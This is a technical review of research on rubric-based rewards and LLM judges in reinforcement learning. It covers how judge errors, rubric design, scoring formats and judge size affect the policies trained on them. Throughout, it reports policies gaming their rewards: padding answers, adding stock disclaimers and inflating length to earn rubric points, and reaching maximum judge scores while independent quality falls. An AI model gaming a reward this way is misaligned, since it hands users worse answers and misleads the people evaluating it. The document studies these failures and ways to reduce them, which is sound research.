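However, long lists can make a judge reject good answers. Asgari and colleagues used responses that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Without criteria, Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With a list of ten general checks, it caught 95% of the unfaithful responses but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. It passed 75% of the faithful responses when the same checks were written as a paragraph, so the list format did matter here. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed the check that prohibited conclusions beyond what the source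 directly supported. Answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference, which the annotators had accepted.

The rule for combining the verdicts made this worse, because a response had to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, independently, only about 60% of good answers (0.95¹⁰) pass them all. With a weighted sum, the same errors would lower a good answer's score by 5% on average, and GRPO would cancel any reduction that was equal across a group, but not one that affected only certain answers. For example, a reward that included the check against inference would favour answers that merely repeat the source, and the policy could learn to stop drawing conclusions that readers want.

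## Rubric scores that rise as answers grow

Training on a rubric can make a policy write worse answers even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, distinguishes this flaw in the rubric from errors by the judge.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics written by language models. They used 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, and ran the training twice in each domain, changing only the judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both domains.

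### When the judge is at fault

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last check, and calculated

share of wrong credits = (weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

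GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They passed criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited statements that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. Longer answers contain more loosely related text that a judge can match to a criterion, which may be one reason medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B.

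### When the list is at fault

An answer meets a criterion of inclusion by containing something, such as a fact or a warning. It meets a criterion of omission by leaving something out, such as an error or an invented detail. Suppose a judge that never makes a mistake scores two replies to the parent of the feverish baby:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | 80-word answer | 400-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
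| Tells the parent to seek urgent care | Inclusion | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names two warning signs | Inclusion | 2 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | Inclusion | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Gives advice on fluids | Inclusion | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests keeping a record of feeds | Inclusion | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Makes no false medical claim | Omission | 1 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

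Every verdict is correct, but the longer answer still scores higher because its three additions add 0.4 and its false claim subtracts only 0.1. Text that matches no criterion does not lower the score, and neither does a second false claim.

The policy isn't given the list of criteria, which strengthens the incentive to write more. If another paragraph has a one-in-five chance of meeting a criterion of weight 1 and a one-in-ten chance of introducing the first false claim, the first possibility adds 0.02 to the expected score and the second subtracts 0.01. The policy can therefore raise its expected score by covering everything that might be on the list.

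Real rubrics favor inclusion just as heavily. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 RubricHub prompts. Criteria of inclusion carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria of omission carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

### Eight checkpoints of one run

The team then followed the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B through eight checkpoints. Its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

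| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +0.421 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.296 |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +0.323 |
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +0.374 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.113 |
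| **All inclusion** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +0.525 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.068 |
| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.087 |
| **All omission** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

The total score rose from 29.2% to 42.7%, almost entirely because of criteria that check whether an answer includes something. Scores rose most for disclaimers, which a policy can add with a stock sentence, and much less for specific statements, which require the policy to know the fact.

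The team subtracted each prompt's average over the eight checkpoints before calculating the correlations, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort them. But length and inclusion both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. Comparing answers of different lengths from a single checkpoint would be a better test.

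The reference judges also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

Answers that met more criteria of inclusion tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of +0.20) but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01), so the lower rating for factual correctness doesn't mean that individual claims became less reliable. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 50 has five. The judges were instructed to rate by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 1 for five or more, so an answer can lose points for accuracy just by making more claims. That seems reasonable for medical advice, where any one error could mislead a parent.

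HealthBench showed the same pattern with a smaller change in length, from 2,067 characters to 3,444. Its rubrics subtract points for faults but give no credit for avoiding them. Mahmoud and colleagues also flipped this scoring, so that avoiding a fault earned credit. If a question has *P* positive points and *N* penalty points, then

flipped score = (P × original score + N) / (P + N)

The original score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 over training, and the flipped score rose from 0.474 to 0.539. Flipping can't change which of two answers to the same question scores higher, as the formula shows. The result confirms that the rise doesn't depend on the scoring convention, but it can't show whether heavier penalties would discourage long answers.

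### Preferences with and without the rubric

The reference judges also compared the trained model's answers directly with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 RubricHub medical prompts. In 304 of these (70%), the judges preferred the trained model's answer when they had the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. The same conflict occurred in 237 of 718 cases (33%) on HealthBench.

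On the RubricHub prompts, the judges picked the same winner with the rubric as without it 27.8% of the time. The rate expected by chance, given how often each comparison favoured each model, was 26.6%. The verdict with the rubric was therefore almost no help in predicting which answer the same judges would prefer without it. On HealthBench, the two verdicts agreed 58.5% of the time, against 47.6% expected by chance, so the physicians' rubrics tracked overall preference somewhat better.

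However, the judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No physicians compared the two models' answers. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one of the trained policies, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the original model in 21% of comparisons under these instructions and in 89% under a different prompt. The two comparisons do conflict, but the size of the conflict depends on how the judges are told to weigh brevity.

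### Changing what the reward counts

Ryu and colleagues compared the usual weighted sum with several alternatives, training the same policy on the same medical rubrics with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge throughout.

| Reward | Average length (characters) | Rubric coverage | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2,432 | 22.6% | – |
| Weighted sum | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
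| With two general criteria, on necessity and correctness | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| With more weight on criteria of omission | 9,106 | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| FORK | 3,533 | 32.5% | 68.0% |

Adding two general criteria barely helped, perhaps because each one gets a single verdict for the whole answer. If all 16 answers in a group contain something unnecessary, they all fail the criterion, so it has no effect on their advantages.

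FORK, the team's own method, judges the answer sentence by sentence. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that address it, so repetition earns little. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and in the simplest version

reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

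In the example of the two replies, precision replaces the criterion on false claims, so coverage includes only the other five criteria. The short reply covers 5/9 of their weight and scores 0.71 if all its sentences are necessary and correct. The long reply covers all five, but scores only 0.62 if 45% of its sentences are necessary and correct.

The 68% preference for FORK is partly due to its reward and the comparison instructions both favouring necessary and correct content. The difference in length is firmer evidence. Every run used the same judge and prompts, so the growth to 9,195 characters came mainly from what the reward counted.

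*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up rubric points, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier points. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer is right for the particular user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in the text.

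Making the answers 42% shorter left the score on the physicians' criteria almost unchanged, at 27.1. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Letting the judge read the whole list and give one score raised it to 36.7. Nearly two-thirds of the loss still remained, so adding up separate criteria explains only part of it.

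The same work tested the reward without training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more item raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score, because the list had no criterion against it. These results support both explanations, since the list lacks penalties and the sum lets minor items outweigh the main one.

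The damage also depends on the task. After similar training on writing prompts, two judges given no rubric preferred the trained policy's answers in nearly every comparison.

### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that better rubrics can delay the decline. It argues that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most harm, because training boosts those answers the most. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1.0 gets 148 times the boost of one with 0.5.

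To rank those answers better, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric for each prompt. The program scores a pool of answers from strong models and picks the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes them and revises the rubric, and the cycle repeats with the new scores. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on medical rubrics refined this way beat a stronger model in 34.4% of comparisons and scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 21.7% and 0.300 when trained on the initial rubrics. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

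Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge in all these runs, so a change of judge doesn't explain the difference. Refinement made the rubrics more specific without turning them into lists of things to avoid. In one example, about a patient with a blood clot behind the eye, all 20 points in the initial rubric were for including particular content, and two strong answers tied at 18. The refined rubric had 27 points, only three of them for avoiding a wrong diagnosis. The tie broke because one answer mentioned urgent imaging and other nerves the clot could affect. Generic padding is unlikely to meet criteria this specific, which may be why the decline came later.

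This is good evidence that specific rubrics delay over-optimisation, but weaker evidence that they stop answers from growing. The main results are win rates and benchmark scores, and both could improve while the answers got longer. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, with instructions to ignore length, and HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include.

### Answers that became shorter

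In *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), training cut the average answer length from 683 to 364 tokens. *Health-SCORE* condensed HealthBench's physician-written rubrics into 29 reusable criteria, and a language model selected the relevant ones for each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average. The criteria include one against long or redundant answers and another against invented clinical information.

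The criterion against length can't fully explain the shorter answers. Training with the physicians' original rubrics for each case also shortened answers, to 425 tokens, and training with five fixed, general criteria shortened them to 601.

The tasks probably contributed. Training used HealthBench's health-data tasks, such as rewriting a clinician's notes in a standard format. In one example, the original model added ear examination findings that nobody had reported, and the trained model left them out. When the task is to reorganise supplied facts, extra content is often an error.

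The training prompts also included the criteria, so the policy could cover those points without adding everything else the judge might check. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, showing the medical rubric to the untrained model raised the weighted share of criteria it met from 25% to 75%, a far larger gain than from training without the rubric in the prompt.

The amount of training also differed greatly. The health dataset has 477 examples, and *Health-SCORE* used about 30 GPU-hours for training and evaluation. Each of the main runs at Scale AI used nearly 600 GPU-hours, running on 16 GPUs for about a day and a half.

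Longer training can do more damage. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an eight-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, every answer the standard run produced late in training reached the length limit. Dropping a random half of the rubric criteria at each step reduced the decline. In science, the reference judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with dropout, compared with 50.4% in the standard run.

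However, a short run doesn't explain why answers would shrink. In the Scale AI run, HealthBench answers had already grown from 2,067 to 2,247 characters after 25 steps and to 2,692 after 75. The content of the rubric, the kind of task and the visibility of the criteria are therefore more likely explanations for the shrinking answers in *Health-SCORE*. Training the same policy on the same prompts, with and without the criterion against length and with the list visible or hidden, would separate the effect of the rubric's content from that of its visibility. The team cautions that a policy can write shorter answers and still exploit the rubric, for instance with stock phrases that the judge easily recognises.

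## Critique before the verdict, after it or not at all

The same rubric can produce different rewards depending on how the judge has to reply. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues kept the questions, rubrics and training settings fixed, changed only the judge's instructions, and trained policies on the resulting rewards. Their main finding is that more accurate judgements did not always produce better policies.

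Two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, were trained using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. The training questions and rubrics came from the medical and science collections of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The medical policies were tested on HealthBench and 500 held-out questions (RaR-Medicine). The science policies were tested on ResearchQA, which contains scholarly questions from 75 fields, and another 500 held-out questions (RaR-Science). A reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded these answers against the rubrics.

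In the standard format, the judge receives one criterion per call, writes a critique, then answers yes or no. Each of the other formats was meant to change one element of that format. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over both policies and all four test sets.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then yes or no | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Yes or no, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
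| Yes or no alone | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| All criteria in one call | 32.9 | 34.8 |

The published comparisons leave out the untrained policies, so they rank the formats without showing how much any policy learned. In a separate test on 200 RaR-Science questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.5, above the 30.2 to 34.9 it reached after training. That test gave partial credit on each criterion, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

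### The order test

Putting the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, ten outright and two tied with another format. Critique first and verdict alone were each best in three, counting ties.

The next table compares the two orders, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Policy and test set | Qwen2.5-3B, critique first | Qwen2.5-3B, verdict first | GPT-OSS-20B, critique first | GPT-OSS-20B, verdict first |
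|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HealthBench | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 15.3 ± 0.5 | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 16.0 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Medicine | 26.6 ± 0.4 | 27.5 ± 0.9 | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 28.2 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ResearchQA | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 41.4 ± 1.8 | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 36.6 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RaR-Science | 30.2 ± 0.3 | 34.6 ± 0.2 | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 33.4 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HealthBench | 26.0 ± 0.5 | 26.1 ± 1.0 | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 26.1 ± 0.5 |
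| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Medicine | 31.3 ± 0.8 | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 32.1 ± 0.4 | 32.5 ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ResearchQA | 55.8 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.6 | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 57.1 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RaR-Science | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.3 | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 52.1 ± 0.9 |

With the weaker judge, giving the verdict first scored higher in all eight rows, by 1.8 points on average. In five of those rows, the lead was larger than the sum of the two standard deviations. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average lead was 0.05 points. Only the difference on ResearchQA was larger than the sum of the standard deviations, and it favoured giving the critique first.

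The 16 comparisons are also not independent, because each trained policy was scored on two tests. The two largest leads, of more than 4 points each, come from training Qwen2.5-1.5B on science with the weaker judge. Without them, the weaker judge's average lead falls to 1.0 point.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge. They concluded that giving the verdict first was still generally preferable because it scored higher than giving the critique first on three of four test sets. But it led by 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 points on those three and trailed by 3.5 on the fourth, so critique first had the higher average. These differences are between each run's best validation scores, and the paper reports no spread.

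### What a later critique can change

Each token in a judge's reply depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out, so the probability of a whole reply splits differently in the two orders:

critique first: P(critique | prompt) × P(verdict | prompt, critique)

verdict first: P(verdict | prompt) × P(critique | prompt, verdict)

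In the second line, the verdict depends only on the prompt, so the training program could stop the judge right after the verdict without changing the reward. A critique written afterwards could affect a verdict only if a later call included it in the prompt or someone trained the judge on it.

In both "verdict first" and "verdict alone", the judge gives its verdict without first writing out reasons. They differ only in their prompts. "Verdict first" asks for a brief justification after the verdict, while "verdict alone" asks for an empty explanation field that "must not contain reasoning". These instructions come before the verdict, so they might affect it, for example if a judge answers differently when told to justify its answer.

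With Qwen2.5-3B, giving the verdict before the critique beat giving the verdict alone by 1.0 point on average, and the verdict alone beat giving the critique first by 0.8. More than half of the 1.8-point gap between verdict first and critique first must therefore come from something other than removing the earlier critique, such as the wording of the prompt or variation between runs.

The order test therefore suggests that a short critique before the verdict did not help these judges and may have hurt the weaker one. It is no evidence that explaining a verdict afterwards makes a judge better. It also provides little evidence about long thinking traces. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes such a trace before it replies. The researchers disabled thinking in their experiments without training, but if some thinking remained during training, the judge reasoned before even its verdict-first replies, which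 could explain why the order hardly mattered for it.

### Does a wrong critique anchor the verdict?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge can base its verdict on a mistake in its own critique. For example, a reply to the parent of the feverish baby might mention a doctor only in passing. The judge could write that the reply recommends seeing a doctor, and then mark the criterion for urgent care as met. If it had given its verdict without writing a critique first, it might have marked the criterion as not met.

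Text placed before a verdict can sway a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on wrong answers, with or without an explanation supporting them. Plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect once those answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the explanation offered no support. However, the plausible explanations came from outside the judge and always defended the answer, whereas a judge's own critique can argue for or against it.

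One of the study's results fits anchoring poorly. If a critique written first anchored the verdict, the two should usually agree. But in seven of eight settings, GPT-OSS-120B, acting as an auditor, found that critiques supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. Critique-first judges seem to have sometimes given verdicts that their critiques didn't support. The comparison isn't decisive, because a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to match.

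Random variation is another possible explanation, since a different sampled critique can lead to a different verdict. Verdicts were most repeatable when the judge gave no critique, and random errors slow training.

To test for anchoring, an experimenter could hold the answers fixed and insert different critiques before the verdict: the judge's own, a corrected version, one with a planted mistake and a neutral text of the same length. If the judge is anchoring on the critique, planted mistakes should change many verdicts, and correcting the judge's own mistakes should fix the verdicts they distorted. In training, one run could use the verdict-first prompt but cut off the reply after the verdict. Any difference between this run and the full verdict-first format would be due to chance, so it would show how large a lead one format could gain by chance alone.

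Larger judges can benefit from giving reasons before the verdict. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether answers met individual criteria. Giving a reason first raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met and unmet criteria, from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. They didn't test a verdict followed by a reason. The labels may also be biased towards judges that reason first, because the models that supplied the labels had written reasons too.

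*Faithful or Fabricated?* argues for recording the evidence before scoring. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then scores only from those notes, which it may not edit. Irrelevant labels influenced its rankings and explanations less under this procedure than when it chose directly. The procedure requires more than a brief critique, since the judge has to tie each remark to a passage. The experiment measured resistance to misleading labels and did not train any policies.

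### Yes or no, or a number

In the second test, the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Suppose one reply tells the parent to see a doctor if the fever lasts, and another doesn't mention a doctor. Both fail the criterion for urgent care, but a judge might give the first a 3 and the second a 0.

Zhang and colleagues use the tie rate, the share of answer pairs within a group that earn the same reward, to measure how well a format separates answers. In their example, a group has eight answers, which make 28 pairs. Six answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. The six equal answers form 15 pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%.

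GRPO can still learn from this group. The average reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the six tied top answers each get an advantage of +0.47, the next gets −0.28 and the last gets −2.56. The update mostly pushes the policy away from the worst answer and cannot distinguish among the best six. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) covers the extreme case for rewards that combine a judge with another check, where the judge gives every answer in a group the same score and so adds nothing to their ranking.

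Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings. They also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, where the average lead was 1.1 points. Three of those eight differences exceed the combined standard deviations.

This test may also have changed the order, since the rating prompt lists the score before the explanation and the standard yes-or-no prompt puts the explanation first. Comparing ratings with the verdict-first yes-or-no format removes that difference. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings still lead in seven of eight comparisons, by about a point on average. With Qwen2.5-3B, they trail in all eight, by 1.5 points, so a finer scale seems to help only if the judge can use it.

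Tie rates alone don't predict which format trains better. With Qwen2.5-3B, the verdict-first format produced more ties than critique first in all four training settings, yet it trained better policies. The clearest case is the medical training of Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-OSS-20B:

| Format | Tied pairs | Groups with all rewards equal | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | 34.8% | 6.2% | 26.1 | 32.1 |
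| Verdict alone | 69.4% | 38.8% | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Verdict first | 36.2% | 8.4% | 26.1 | 32.5 |

When the scorer gave only a verdict, more than a third of the groups had tied scores and so provided no training signal, yet the policy ended up about as good. The tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run per format, so later steps or other runs may have differed. Ties also do no harm when the answers are equally good.

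### One call for the whole rubric

In the third test, the judge checked each answer against the whole rubric in one call instead of separate calls. This method needs fewer calls, but it gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Its average score was 1.2 points lower with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.4 lower with GPT-OSS-20B. Six of the differences exceed the combined spread, and separate calls did better in all six. With the seven-billion-parameter policy, each method did better on two of the four test sets.

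Batching made the small judge more permissive. It passed more of the criteria that an answer met, but also more of those that the answer failed. Its share of yes verdicts rose at every position in the rubric, most of all in the early and middle parts. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

GRPO would cancel leniency that raised every reward equally. But if all eight answers pass the early criteria, the criteria near the end of the list have more influence on the advantages, regardless of their importance. In science training, batching raised Qwen2.5-3B's tie rate from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. Batching also lets earlier critiques and verdicts affect later verdicts, while separate calls prevent this.

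Pan and colleagues found a larger advantage for separate calls. When judges gave reasons, using one criterion per call raised accuracy by 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 11.7 points for GPT-4.1. Their selection of criteria probably enlarged the gap. They kept only criteria on which four judges had disagreed after seeing the whole list in one call, and took the labels from later verdicts on each criterion individually.

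### Scales and wording

Even the numbers on the scale affect a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale, 93.3 with 0–10 and 89.9 with 0.74–1.48. Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale.

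The judge seems to favour familiar round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases. Telling it to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on a reference scale. That share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of maths problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, where the judge has to assess general quality.

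A uniform shift or stretch of the scores does not affect GRPO, so a change of scale matters when it alters the order of answers or creates ties. On the 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score in 78.9% of cases. If that rate applied independently to each answer in a group of eight, at least 62% of pairs would tie, and about 15% of groups would contain only fives. Answers to the same question tend to be similar in quality, so the real figures could be higher.

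Small changes in the instructions have similar effects. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five judge models for a score from 1 to 5 and then varied the prompt. Listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Replacing 1 to 5 with Roman numerals changed 16.5% and 33.0%, respectively.

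Scores can change without getting worse. Reversing the descriptions changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores on that benchmark, but their rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.52. Including a reference answer labelled as a 5 changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores and improved its agreement with people. But when the reference answer carried a score from 1 to 4, some judges tended to give the new answer a similar score. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reference answers with full marks.

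The format also affects how much judges agree. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers. When the judges graded the whole list in one call without giving reasons, the resulting scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they graded each item in a separate call and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

### Accuracy and training results

Zhang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a fixed set of answers. In two of their three tests, higher accuracy mostly went with better training results. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings, and batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight.

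When ratings were compared with yes-or-no verdicts, however, the more accurate format did not usually train the better policy. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate in all four settings but trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three settings but trained better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't directly comparable, however. For yes-or-no verdicts, a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. For ratings, the reference is the average of three models' scores, and accuracy drops by 0.1 for each point of difference. If the reference models average 7 and the judge gives a 5, its accuracy on that criterion is 0.8. With yes-or-no verdicts, it would have been 1 if the judge and the reference models had all answered yes. The lower accuracy of ratings may come partly from the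 measure. The measure also matters in *Autorubric* (2026), where a judge matched the reference exactly on only 38–58% of graded items but came within one step on 85–93%.

The comparison between judges supports the main finding without relying on that measure. In the verdict-first format, policies trained with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge averaged 35.9, while those trained with the much larger GPT-OSS-20B averaged 35.3. *QUBRIC* (2026) also found that three judges, ranging from a 32-billion-parameter model to Claude Sonnet, trained policies of similar quality. It attributes this to how reliably a judge applies a rubric and distinguishes between answers, which does not necessarily improve with general ability. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so the policy trained with it reached the length limit more often.

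Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, the average reward rises slowly, even if the model ranks every pair correctly. In their experiments, a reward model with perfect rankings but scores that were close together improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Across six reward models, the spread of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data.

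Those experiments used a method that subtracts a baseline from the rewards but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would restore compressed differences to full size, so compression should matter less there unless it creates ties or makes the differences small relative to the noise. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs with less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

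## Judges that reason at length, used as trainers

The critiques in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were brief, but a reasoning judge can write hundreds of tokens before it decides. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Think-J* that training a judge to do this raises its accuracy on fixed benchmarks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale ran a controlled experiment to test whether such judges also train better policies.

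Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, reasoning at high effort. Smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then learned to imitate it. Judges without reasoning learned to output only the score. Reasoning judges learned to reproduce the reference judge's thinking traces along with its scores, a step that researchers call distillation. They then practised with GRPO, where each judgement earned

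reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that gave a 7 where the reference judge gave a 9 earned 1 − 4/81 = 0.95. This last stage mainly reduced malformed replies, such as those that repeated themselves endlessly, from 5–10% of the judges' replies to less than 1%.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The policies were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the mean of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. As training went on, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

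### Scores that parted and scores that rose together

The policies exploited every judge that did not reason. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. A penalty for drifting from the original model, tried at four strengths, did not help either.

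Size has a similar effect when the right answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned school maths from Qwen2.5 judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gives these results:

| Judge's size | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
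|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% → 61% |

Training with the largest judge did the least damage, but it did not measurably improve the policy's maths. Rewarding the same policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points.

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies again earned nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Only the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed the earlier pattern, in a milder form.

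### What the best-scoring policy had learned

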